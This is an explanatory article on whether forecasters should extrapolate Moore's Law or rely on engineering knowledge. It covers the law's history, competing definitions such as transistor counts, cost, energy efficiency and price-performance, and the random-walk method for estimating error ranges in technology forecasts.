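# Moore's Law as a forecasting assumption: when to extrapolate the trend and when to rely on engineering knowledge

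## What Moore's Law says and the question it raises for forecasters

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate, about every two years since 1975. The count is for the chip with the lowest cost per component. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, named it. The law describes what one industry has achieved, and no principle of physics requires the trend to continue. Even so, people have long used it to predict when computers of a given power will exist, and some have used those predictions to estimate dates for artificial intelligence.

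### Transistors, chips and process nodes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Computers store data and calculate by turning very large numbers of these switches on and off. Around 1960 workers still built most circuits by hand, wiring together separate transistors, resistors (which limit current), capacitors (which hold charge) and diodes (which let current pass in one direction). Moore's word "components" covers all four.

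IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* recounts how this changed. In 1959 Jean Hoerni of Fairchild invented a flat transistor that lay within the surface of a silicon wafer, and his colleague Robert Noyce showed how to put insulation and aluminium wiring on top of several such transistors at once. The result was an integrated circuit, or chip, which is a whole circuit in a single piece of silicon. Fairchild announced its first chip, which had four transistors, in 1961.

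In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares making a chip to printing. A machine projects patterns of light onto a wafer, and chemical reactions deposit material in some places and etch it away in others. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into separate chips. Because each printing produces all the components at once, a chip with a hundred components takes about as long to print as a chip with ten. Some chips come out faulty, and the share that work is called the yield.

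A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. To fit twice as many components into the same area, engineers must shrink each side of a component to about 71% of its former length (one divided by the square root of two), which is why node names have run in steps such as 14, 10 and 7 nanometres. The industry named nodes after the capacity of memory chips until the early 1990s, when it switched to the size of the transistor's features. Today a name such as "3 nm" identifies a generation and no longer matches any physical length on the chip.

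### Moore's 1965 article

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore wanted to persuade readers that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics. The only real customers for chips then were NASA and the US military, and sceptics overestimated how much yield would fall as chips held more transistors. They reasoned that if one transistor in five works, the chance that all eight on a chip work is 0.2⁸, or about three in a million. IEEE Spectrum explains that this calculation wrongly treats the failures as independent. Defects take up space, so a single flaw often ruins two neighbouring transistors, and crowding them reduces yield much less than the calculation implies.

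Moore based his argument on how the cost per component changes with the number of components on a chip. On a simple chip, the manufacturer pays for a piece of silicon and a package whatever the circuit contains, so doubling the components nearly halves the cost of each. Past a certain point, adding components makes so many chips defective that the cost of each working component rises again. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was about ten in 1962, according to *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995), and 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

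A second graph in the 1965 article plotted the number of components against the year for five devices. Moore did not name the devices, but David Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, worked out what they probably were from a handwritten memo that had surfaced two years earlier. The component counts below come from Laws and from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*. The last column gives each count as a power of two, the scale Moore used.

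| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Power of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 0 |
| 1962 | Three-input logic gate | 7 | 2.8 |
| 1963 | Half shift register (probable) | 18 | 4.2 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, a one-bit store | 34 | 5.1 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 5.9 |

That makes almost six doublings in six years. Moore drew a straight line through the points and continued it for another decade. The line gives 64 (2^6) components in 1965 and 65,536 (2^16) in 1975, which Moore rounded to 65,000. Later accounts that start the forecast at "about 64" components therefore use the line's value. The actual chip had 58, and Moore's text mentions 50.

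Microprocessor Report (2004) complained that the article's numbers are inconsistent, because 50 doubled ten times is 51,200. Moore's figure for 1975 is consistent if one starts from the trend line instead of from 50. His figure for 1970 is not, because the line gives about 2,000 components and Moore wrote 1,000, which he took from the cost curves.

Five points are a thin basis for a thousandfold extrapolation. In a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said he had no sense of how precise the forecast was, and that his argument about cheap electronics did not depend on precision. The forecast was still close. Fairchild's chips for 1966 and 1967 had 125 and roughly 264 components, compared with the 128 and 256 he had projected. By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, one doubling short of the forecast after ten years.

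### Two years, and the popular "18 months"

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) told an engineering conference that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade, because designers had removed nearly all the wasted space on a chip. Thirty years later, he said the actual pace since 1975 had been closer to one doubling every 21 months.

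The version most people quote, a doubling every 18 months, did not come from Moore. "I never said 18 months," he told Scientific American. Microprocessor Report (2005), a transcript of a public conversation between Moore and Mead, gives the best account of its origin. Dave House, a former Intel manager, explained that a doubling of transistors every two years had allowed microprocessor performance to double about every 18 months. Intel's marketing promoted the performance figure because it helped sell processors, and people then repeated it as a figure for transistors. Moore agreed with this explanation during the conversation.

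A year earlier, the same publication had given a different account, in which unnamed people chose 18 months as the midpoint between 12 and 24. It cited no source, and House was speaking about his own work, so his account deserves more weight. The 18-month figure may have lasted partly because memory chips, which are simpler to design than processors, happened to double their component counts at about that rate, according to IEEE Spectrum.

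The confusion appeared early in AI forecasting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) describes Moore's Law in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months, though he acknowledges in a note that Moore's original statement was about the density of transistors on a chip.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when equal stretches of time multiply it by equal amounts. If it starts at N₀ and its doubling time is T, then after a time t it has reached

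N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

On ordinary graph paper this curve lies almost flat for a long while and then shoots upwards. A logarithmic scale spaces the axis by multiplication, so that each step up doubles the quantity. Taking logarithms to base 2 of both sides gives

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T

and this is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. The last column of the table of Fairchild chips shows it in numbers, rising by roughly one a year. A longer doubling time means a shallower line, and Moore's revision of 1975 amounted to a bend in it.

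Small differences in T matter a great deal. The table covers the three doubling times in common use and a fourth, 30 months, based on a half-serious proposal in Microprocessor Report. It suggested that the interval should lengthen by six months every decade, which would have brought it to 30 months by 2000.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Years to grow about 1,000 times |
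|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | about 1,000 times | 10 |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100 times | 15 |
| 24 months | 41% | 32 times | 20 |
| 30 months | 32% | 16 times | 25 |

Over longer periods, different doubling times give widely different results, and a forecaster has to get the starting value right as well as the rate. Starting from 50 components in 1965, Microprocessor Report calculated that a chip in 2004 should have 27.4 trillion transistors with a 12-month doubling time, 3.3 billion with 18 months and 37 million with 24 months. It judged the last figure about right, but the Intel processors it listed for comparison had between 125 million and 592 million, so the 24-month figure was too low by a factor of at least three. Much of the error comes from the starting point, since the two-year rate applies only from 1975. Starting from that year's 32,000 components and doubling every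 two years gives about 740 million for 2004, fairly close to the largest chip on the list.

When forecasters use Moore's Law to predict a date, an error in the doubling time can make the date wrong by years. Bostrom took 10^17 operations per second as an upper estimate of the human brain's processing power and asked when supercomputers would match it. The answer was about 2015 with a doubling time of 12 months and 2024 with a doubling time of 18 months.

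### Trend extrapolation and engineering forecasts

Continuing a line in this way is called trend extrapolation. The forecaster projects the past rate of change without modeling its causes. An engineering forecast instead starts with the particular devices, manufacturing steps and costs that would lead to each stage, and an estimate of how long each would take.

Moore's 1965 article uses both extrapolation and engineering knowledge to assess the same chip. Moore extended the trend line to predict a chip with 65,000 components by 1975, then considered whether such a chip was physically plausible. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart. That spacing allows 500 to the inch and 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch, on wafers that were already an inch or more across. This calculation leaves no room for wiring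 between the components, but Moore pointed to work then under way on stacking the wiring in layers above them.

Moore got the year for the 65,000-component chip only from the trend line. His calculation would have come out the same whether the industry needed five years or thirty to make such a chip cheaply. To make an engineering forecast, he would have had to say how manufacturers would raise their yields, what that would cost and how long it would take. On yields, he wrote only that no fundamental obstacle existed and that the remaining work was engineering. So in 1965 there was no known route to the chip, if a known route means that someone has shown the device works and someone can estimate how it will be made, what it will cost and when it will arrive.

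### Evidence in its own right, or a default

Some writers think that such lines carry information about the future. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes a US Air Force office that plotted aircraft speed records in 1953. The curve implied orbital speed within four years, which hardly anyone believed, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Kelly argues that such regularities come from the technology itself. The density of data on magnetic disks, for instance, was growing exponentially from 1956, before anyone had announced a law that engineers could treat as a target. The Sputnik story is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kelly picked it knowing how it ended, and it doesn't show how often similar curves have been wrong.

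Moore and Mead, whom Kelly quotes, instead thought the trend continued because companies believed in it, feared falling behind and spent what it took to keep up. If they are right, manufacturers' plans sustain the trend, and a forecaster who can see those plans has less to learn from extrapolating it.

The more modest view treats the trend as a default. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* describes such laws as setting a baseline expectation, which a new warning of their end should not change unless it has better reasons behind it than the earlier false ones. Moore's experience fits this view. He wrote in 1995 that he had never been able to see more than a couple of chip generations ahead in any detail, and yet new generations kept arriving. Even one of the best-informed people in the industry normally did not know how chips further off than that would be made.

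Bostrom and Moore would rely on the trend for different periods. Bostrom thought the law's record gave some reason to expect it to hold for another ten or fifteen years. Beyond that, he thought a forecaster should look directly at what is physically feasible, though he conceded that feasibility studies don't show when anything will happen. On Moore's account, engineers can foresee the near future, and forecasters have to rely on the trend for anything later.

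The question for forecasters is whether Moore's Law is evidence about the future or only a default to use when nothing better is known. The answer matters most when extrapolation and engineering knowledge give different dates. Suppose the trend line predicts a certain chip in 2030, but every company able to make it has a working device, a factory under construction and a target of 2033. If half a century of regular doubling is evidence, forecasters should move their estimate from 2033 some way towards 2030. If the trend was only a substitute for knowledge that nobody had, they should ignore it now that the companies have that knowledge.

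## Choosing which quantity to extrapolate

Before extending a trend line, a forecaster has to decide what the line measures. People use "Moore's Law" for at least five quantities, and the table gives the pace of each.

| Quantity | Unit | Historical rate | Most recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Transistors on one chip | Doubled every 1.8 years, 1971–2006 | Uncertain, because makers disclose less |
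| Density | Transistors per square millimetre | Doubled every 2 to 3 years | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Cost per transistor | Dollars | Fell 20–30% a year until about 2012 | Flat as of 2023, rising at the newest nodes |
| Energy per operation | Joules, or the inverse, computations per kilowatt-hour | Efficiency doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 | Every 2.6 years after 2000; every 1.6 years for AI chips, 2007–2025 |
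| Price-performance | Computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar | Doubled every 2 to 2.5 years for AI chips, 2007–2025 | Every 1.7 years, 2023–2025 |

For decades, the choice of quantity hardly affected a forecast. Smaller transistors cost less, switched faster and used less power, so the same advance in manufacturing improved all five quantities. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that between 1975 and 2009 the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years and their energy efficiency every 1.52 years, not far from the 1.8 years for transistor counts. The trends diverged after about 2000, and ten-year forecasts based on different quantities can now differ by a factor of more than 50.

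### Several laws under one name

The meaning of the name had begun to change long before that. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), argued that the law had never described the industry accurately and that people had preserved it by changing what it meant. Moore made the first change himself. In 1965 he counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he counted them on the most complex chips available. By 1979 he was calling the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips on his graph were below it by a factor of between ten and a thousand.

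Others went further, applying an 18-month doubling to the processing power of a chip, then to the computing power of whole machines, and then to the price of that power. The first step assumes that more transistors bring proportionally faster processing, the second that memory and software keep up with the processor, and the third that buyers receive the gains as lower prices.

Tuomi tested these versions separately. He plotted transistor counts for Intel's microprocessors from 1971 to the late 1990s. The doubling time was about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor and 54 months across the Pentium families. Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second, which ran to 1995, had a doubling time of a little over three years. He also collected economists' price estimates that adjust for quality, so that a faster machine at the same price counts as a price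 drop. Most estimates available around 1990 showed prices falling 20% to 30% a year.

Tuomi's price test miscalculates halving times because it treats each annual fall as a rise of the same percentage. By one estimate, desktop prices fell 41% a year from 1994 to 1999, and he gave a halving time of 24 months. But a price falling at that rate is at 59% of its starting value after one year and 35% after two, so it halves in about 16 months. By that estimate, prices fell faster than the 18-month version of Moore's Law that he rejected. That version still fails for earlier decades, when prices fell 20% to 30% a year and took 37 to 23 months to halve. The late 1990s remain uncertain because another estimate put the annual fall at only 17%.

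Moore's Law can be defended well on transistor counts. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, or one doubling every 24.5 months. The slow stretch in the Pentium years came partly from packaging. Intel had put some fast memory on a separate chip beside the processor, and later moved it onto the processor, which took one model from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a few months. Tuomi also included cheap and mobile processors, whereas Moore's curve since 1975 had covered only the most complex chips. So the two-year rate held for the leading chips over three decades, though not from one product family to the next.

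A milder reading of the same history is that several laws succeeded one another, each roughly right for a while. Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips from 1965 to 1968, because none on sale then came close to the limit he was plotting. His forecast that year assumed that a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, would sustain annual doubling until about 1980. The devices failed because background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came almost at once. Ordinary memory chips then became the usual measure. Across 43 of them, sold from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, density doubled about every 26 months. Later, people also used microprocessors, often plotting their speed instead of their transistor counts.

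On this reading, the law seemed to hold because people changed what it measured as the industry changed. A defender can reply that Moore predicted the two-year rate before it began, and that a steady doubling time of 26 months over nearly two decades is a real regularity. That defense works only for a forecaster who chooses the quantity and the type of chip at the start and keeps to them.

### Components per chip and density

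The number of components on a chip is its density multiplied by its area, so a larger area can raise the count while density stays constant. Density depends mainly on the process node, and each new node should in principle double it. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) reports that new nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after that.

Real chips improved more slowly than this. According to figures Intel gave investors in 2015, the average area per transistor shrank by only 38% at each node between 2002 and 2012, because the wiring between transistors took up more room. That implies density doubled about every 2.9 years. Flamm thought it odd that the reduction was exactly the same at five nodes in a row, and suspected that Intel had used a long-run trend in place of measurements. By 2017 the wait for Intel's next node was approaching four years.

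Current rates are harder to establish. Intel published both the area and the transistor count of many of its chips until 2010, then stopped. The word "chip" has also become ambiguous. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres, where they do much of the world's AI computing. These GPUs had grown almost as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so in 2024 Nvidia began joining separate pieces of silicon in one package. Anyone who counts the package as one chip will record a jump in components even if density has not improved.

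### Cost per transistor and the 28 nm dispute

Flamm splits the cost of making a transistor into two factors:

cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of working silicon) × (area of silicon ÷ transistor)

The area of a transistor halved with each node. The cost of processing each square centimetre rose only slowly, because the industry periodically moved to larger wafers, which reduced it. If that cost stays constant, a new node every three years reduces the cost of a transistor by 21% a year, and one every two years by almost 30%. Intel expected another move to larger wafers at its 22 nm node in 2012, but it never happened. According to Intel's 2015 figures, processing the same area cost 2.5 times as much in 2014 as in 2002. Transistors had shrunk so much that each still cost only 11% as much, a fall of about 17% a year.

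Those figures conflict with Intel's earlier ones. In 2012, Intel showed investors costs falling by about 30% a year in the mid-2000s and by 18% more recently. The 2015 figures showed costs falling by only 12% to 18% in the mid-2000s, then by 19% at the newest node. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from counting the transistors on real chips to calculating a theoretical density. If so, the apparent acceleration is weak evidence that Moore's Law was still holding.

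By contrast, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay others to make them, all complained publicly that after the 28 nm node their costs had started falling more slowly or stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the next node and stayed on 28 nm for five years. In 2015 a marketing director at Samsung, which makes chips for other companies, said that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm.

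Flamm argues that both sides could be right, because fixed costs had soared. Printing a chip requires a set of masks, the stencils for its patterns. A set cost at most $700,000 at the 130 nm node but $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. A 14 nm set adds $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer when spread over 5,000 wafers, and $20,000 to $36,000 when spread over 500, on top of roughly $6,000 to $10,000 per wafer for processing. Intel made perhaps 300 to 400 million processors a year, so it could spread the cost over far more chips than most of its rivals' customers could.

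Later evidence favours the customers. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google told an engineering conference that cost per transistor had stalled at 28 nm and stayed flat from one generation to the next. The remark was publicised by Zvi Or-Bach, who had made the same claim in 2014. His company develops three-dimensional chips and would gain if conventional shrinking stopped being economical, but Google has no such stake. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reported Shah's result as an increase in cost, which goes beyond the wording of his slide. According to Creative Strategies' market analysis *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, cost per transistor is now rising at N2 and A16, the newest nodes of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The largest producers may have seen costs fall for some years after 28 nm, but for everyone else the decline ended there, and forecasters should not extend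 it.

### Energy per operation

Koomey and colleagues measured a computer's energy efficiency as the number of computations it could do per kilowatt-hour at full load. From 1946 to 2009, efficiency doubled every 1.57 years as computers moved from vacuum tubes to separate transistors and then to chips. This trend became known as Koomey's law.

Jonathan Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD revised this estimate in a 2016 Electronic Design article, reporting that the doubling time had been around 2.6 years since about 2000. A doubling time of 1.6 years gives a 76-fold gain over ten years, compared with only 14-fold for 2.6 years. The first study included nine of the slower years, but they barely affected the single line it fitted to more than six decades of data.

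Both rates describe computers at full load, but most computers spend only 1% to 2% of their time there, so Koomey and Naffziger also estimated efficiency in typical use, which designers can improve by having idle parts switch off. For servers between 2009 and 2016, typical-use efficiency doubled every 1.7 years, while full-load efficiency doubled every 2.9 years. They expected the faster rate to slow as idle power approached zero.

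For AI chips the record looks better. Del Sozzo and colleagues took the fastest Nvidia data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that operations per joule doubled every 1.57 years. The match with Koomey's original figure is a coincidence. The GPU series switches in 2016 from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster because each number has fewer digits. From 2017 it also includes circuits built for the matrix multiplications used in AI. Neither change would help a program that needs high precision as much.

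### Price-performance

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures price-performance as floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per 2024 dollar, using each chip's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic. It counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings. The growth rate depends heavily on the choice of precision. Across all Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% in 32-bit, doubling about every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. In the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific simulation, it grew by only 4.9% a year on GPUs with few 64-bit circuits. These figures use prices unadjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would raise the growth rates somewhat.

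The most recent estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI measures performance as a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in its arithmetic, so a chip that runs twice as fast by halving its precision scores no better. Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data dominated by one change of product are a weak basis for a ten-year forecast.

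Price-performance can improve while cost per transistor stays the same if designers get more useful work out of each transistor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Price-performance also depends on profit margins, so the trend would change if Nvidia raised or cut its prices, even if the technology stayed the same.

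### One question, three answers

Suppose a research group asks in 2026 how many times more computing it will be able to do in ten years. Three of the quantities give these answers:

| Quantity extrapolated | Rate | Growth in ten years | Years to grow 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Doubling every two years | 32 times | 10 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 49% a year | 54 times | 8.7 |
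| Operations per joule of AI chips | 55% a year | 82 times | 7.9 |

The highest answer is more than two and a half times the lowest, and other choices of quantity widen the gap. Koomey's 2.6-year doubling for general-purpose computers gives a 14-fold increase. Cost per transistor has been flat since 28 nm, so extrapolating it gives no growth.

The right choice depends on what limits the group. The answer is 54 times if the group has a fixed budget for chips, and 82 times if it has a fixed supply of electricity. If both are fixed and fully used today, the answer is 54 times, because the money runs out first. The figure of 32 applies to what a single chip will contain, so it is not the answer in any of these cases.

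A workable rule is to extrapolate the quantity that has the same unit as the answer. Whether a design will fit on a chip depends on density and area. A manufacturer planning its costs needs cost per transistor at its own production volume, and a phone designer needs energy efficiency in typical use. Forecasting the world's total AI computing capacity also requires a forecast of spending, which none of the five quantities provides. The forecaster should also state the class of chip, the precision of the arithmetic and whether prices are adjusted for inflation, and use the same definitions for the past data and the forecast.

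Sometimes the only good data are for a quantity other than the one being forecast. The forecaster then has to convert one into the other, and this conversion is a second forecast that can be wrong even if the first is right. For example, many people used transistor counts to predict processor speeds, but this stopped working around 2004, when clock speeds stopped rising while transistor counts continued to grow.

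## Extrapolating the trend and stating the error

Once a forecaster has chosen a quantity, extending its past rate of change to a future date takes one line of arithmetic. Estimating how far off the result could be is harder, but planners need that estimate because an error of a factor of two calls for different decisions than an error of a factor of a hundred.

Forecasters extend trends in many ways, and Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) noted in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies, that no method is generally accepted as the best. The most useful method here comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), who derived a formula for the size of its errors in *How predictable is technological progress?* and checked the formula against thousands of forecasts of past costs. They used the cost of one unit of a technology, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity, because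 unit costs can be compared across industries. Researchers in this field often use "Moore's law" for any steady exponential fall in cost over time, which is called a "time trend" below.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond take the natural logarithm of the cost, y, and assume that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative when the cost is falling. The shock in year t, n(t), has an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. Statisticians call this process a random walk with drift.

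To make a forecast, one first estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. The changes add up to the difference between the last cost and the first, so the estimate depends only on those two points. The volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around their average. The forecast for τ years ahead then starts at the latest observed cost and adds the drift once for each year:

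forecast of y(t + τ) = y(t) + μτ

Converting this back from logarithms gives the median cost, which the actual cost is as likely to exceed as to fall below.

The forecast can be wrong because new shocks will occur, and because the estimated drift differs from the true one. Each future year adds a variance of K², so τ years add K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, and this multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

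variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With a long record and a short horizon, nearly all the error comes from future shocks. The two parts are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, and beyond that the uncertain drift matters more. Moore's 1965 forecast was in that range. He used six years of data to look ten years ahead, so τ is 10 and τ²/m is about 17. (He was forecasting component counts, though, and Farmer and Lafond tested the formula only on costs.)

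### Why shocks accumulate

In a random walk, every shock changes the cost permanently. If a manufacturer introduces a better process a year early, the next process builds on it, and all later costs start from the lower level. A delay carries forward in the same way. The forecast error therefore grows with the horizon even when the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

The traditional method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of past costs by regression. This assumes that

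y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where e(t) is a separate deviation for each year. A cost far above the line this year is expected to be back near it next year, so deviations never add up. Suppose the drift is known exactly and the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 0.24. On the regression assumption, the 95% range is a factor of 1.6 either side of the forecast, whether the forecast is for next year or for 16 years ahead. If shocks accumulate, their standard deviation after 16 years is four times as large, and the range is a factor of 6.6 either side. In practice, a line fitted to a random walk would leave deviations larger than 0.24, and the uncertain slope would widen the range a little. The stated range would still grow too slowly.

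A forecast from a fitted line can also start at the wrong value. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used regression to forecast the cost of solar electricity from data ending in 2009. Expensive materials had pushed costs above the long-run line in the preceding years, so the forecast began with a sharp one-year drop back to it. The researchers considered starting from the latest cost instead, but kept the regression because earlier writers had stated laws like Moore's that way and because it gave more stable errors.

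Farmer and Lafond compared the two approaches and found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. Most of their cost records, often only 15 or 20 years long, are too short for a direct statistical test of whether shocks are permanent, so the case for the random walk depends mainly on how well it forecasts.

### Testing the formula on past costs

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware, household appliances and foods. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, which left 53.

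They then made hindcasts. For each technology, they took six years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record. They moved the window forward one year at a time and repeated this until the record ended. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. To pool the results, they divided each error by the volatility estimated for that technology at the time of the forecast. Many of these forecasts share data, so they are far from independent. To allow for this, the researchers simulated cost histories of the same lengths and applied the same procedure to them.

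The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but they were too large throughout. The average squared error was about twice the predicted value. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelation, a tendency for an unusually good year to follow another good year and a bad year to follow a bad one. They changed the model so that each year's change also includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock:

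y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

Here v(t) is the new shock in year t. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the observed ones for forecasts 3 to 20 years ahead. For forecasts one and two years ahead, the predicted errors were slightly too small, but chance could explain the difference. The distribution of forecast errors also had the predicted shape.

The researchers chose 0.63 because it gave the best match, so the agreement partly reflects that choice. The match is still some evidence, because one number had to fit 20 horizons at once. But when they estimated θ separately for each technology, the weighted average was only 0.25, and their tests rejected that value. The higher figure may therefore be compensating for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time. It works best as an empirical correction that makes the error range wide enough.

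Forecast errors shrank as the researchers lengthened the window from four yearly changes to 16, so forecasters should generally use the longest record available. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but at longer horizons actual progress was slightly slower than forecast. There is less evidence for those longer horizons because fewer technologies have long enough records.

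### A worked example with transistors

Farmer and Lafond use 38 years of data to estimate a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 for the cost of transistors. A drift of −0.50 multiplies the cost by e^(−0.50), or 0.61, each year, so the cost falls 39% a year and halves about every 17 months. This is faster than the 20% to 30% a year that Flamm's calculations imply, so a forecaster should say which series a rate comes from.

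Over ten years the logarithm of the cost should fall by 10 × 0.50 = 5. The median forecast is therefore a fall by a factor of e^5, or about 148. Thirty-eight years of data contain 37 yearly changes, so the error range follows from

τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7

The standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √12.7 = 0.86. The multiplier for a 95% range is 2.03 rather than the usual 1.96, because the volatility is itself an estimate. The range is therefore 5 ± 1.73 on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a fall by a factor of between 26 and 840.

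Autocorrelation widens this range. With θ included, the formula becomes

variance of the error = K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

Setting θ to 0.63 raises the multiplier of K² from 12.7 to 22.9. The standard deviation rises to 1.15, and the 95% range for the fall in cost becomes a factor of 14 to about 1,530. The table gives the same calculation for other horizons.

| Years ahead | Median fall in cost | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, θ = 0.63 |
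|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 times | 4 to 39 times | 3 to 56 times |
| 10 | 148 times | 26 to 840 times | 14 to 1,530 times |
| 20 | 22,000 times | 1,500 to 330,000 times | 560 to 870,000 times |

The transistor series alone gives a θ of 0.19, which makes the ten-year range about 20 to 1,100. Farmer and Lafond consider estimates for single technologies unreliable because most of the records are so short. The transistor record is one of the longer ones, so a forecaster could defend either figure, but the wider range is safer.

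The same calculation can give a range of dates. With θ at 0.63, a 148-fold fall in cost lies inside the 95% range at every horizon from about 6.5 to 16.4 years. A forecaster who expects that fall to take ten years should therefore allow for it to come three or four years early or about six years late. The range extends further on the late side because the forecast error grows with the horizon.

Volatility matters as much as drift. DRAM, the main working memory in computers, has almost the same drift as the transistor in this dataset, at −0.45, but its volatility is 0.38. Over ten years the median fall is 90-fold, and even if shocks are independent, the range runs from 6-fold to 1,400-fold. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also tended to be more volatile. The transistor was unusually steady for a technology that improved so fast, which may help explain why people came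 to trust the trend.

### What the error range leaves out

The hindcasts include only technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond decided which to keep by looking at each full record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. A technology whose early gains later reversed could also be dropped, and excluding such cases makes extrapolation look safer than it is. Their results held when they removed half of the 53 remaining technologies at random, but that check cannot reveal a bias that all 53 share.

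Steady improvement is also rare. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) states that inflation-adjusted costs stay roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies, but that once a technology has a record of improvement, its rate tends to persist. The transistor had such a record for decades. If a new kind of computing device has improved for only three years, the method gives no special reason to expect further improvement.

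Structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the rate of improvement, are a bigger problem for chips. The cost records contain several breaks, which enlarge the measured errors. In effect, the method assumes the same risk of a break for every technology in every year. Forecasters therefore cannot use it to predict that a particular trend is about to end, as the rise in processor clock speeds did around 2004.

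Extrapolation would have badly missed the recent path of cost per transistor, which has been roughly flat for most chip buyers since about 2012. If a forecaster that year had applied the drift of −0.50 to the next ten years, a flat decade would have been more than four standard deviations from the forecast, even with θ at 0.63, with a probability of less than one in 10,000. If the forecaster had instead assumed a fall of 20% a year, the slow end of the range before 2012, and kept the other values the same, the probability would have been about 3%. Using the longest record is the better policy across many technologies, but here knowledge of the recent slowdown would have improved the forecast far more than extra years of data.

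A break in the trend can also speed progress up. *From Sputnik to Starship*, which studies the cost of putting cargo into orbit, reports evidence that improvement accelerated from about 2010. A forecaster who used the older rate would have underestimated how fast costs would fall.

The formula also includes no physical limits, so the median cost of a transistor keeps falling by 39% a year however far the line is extended. LessWrong's wiki entry on *technological forecasting* points out that an exponential curve looks the same as the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off. Past costs alone therefore cannot show where the decline will level off, and a forecaster has to learn that from physics or engineering.

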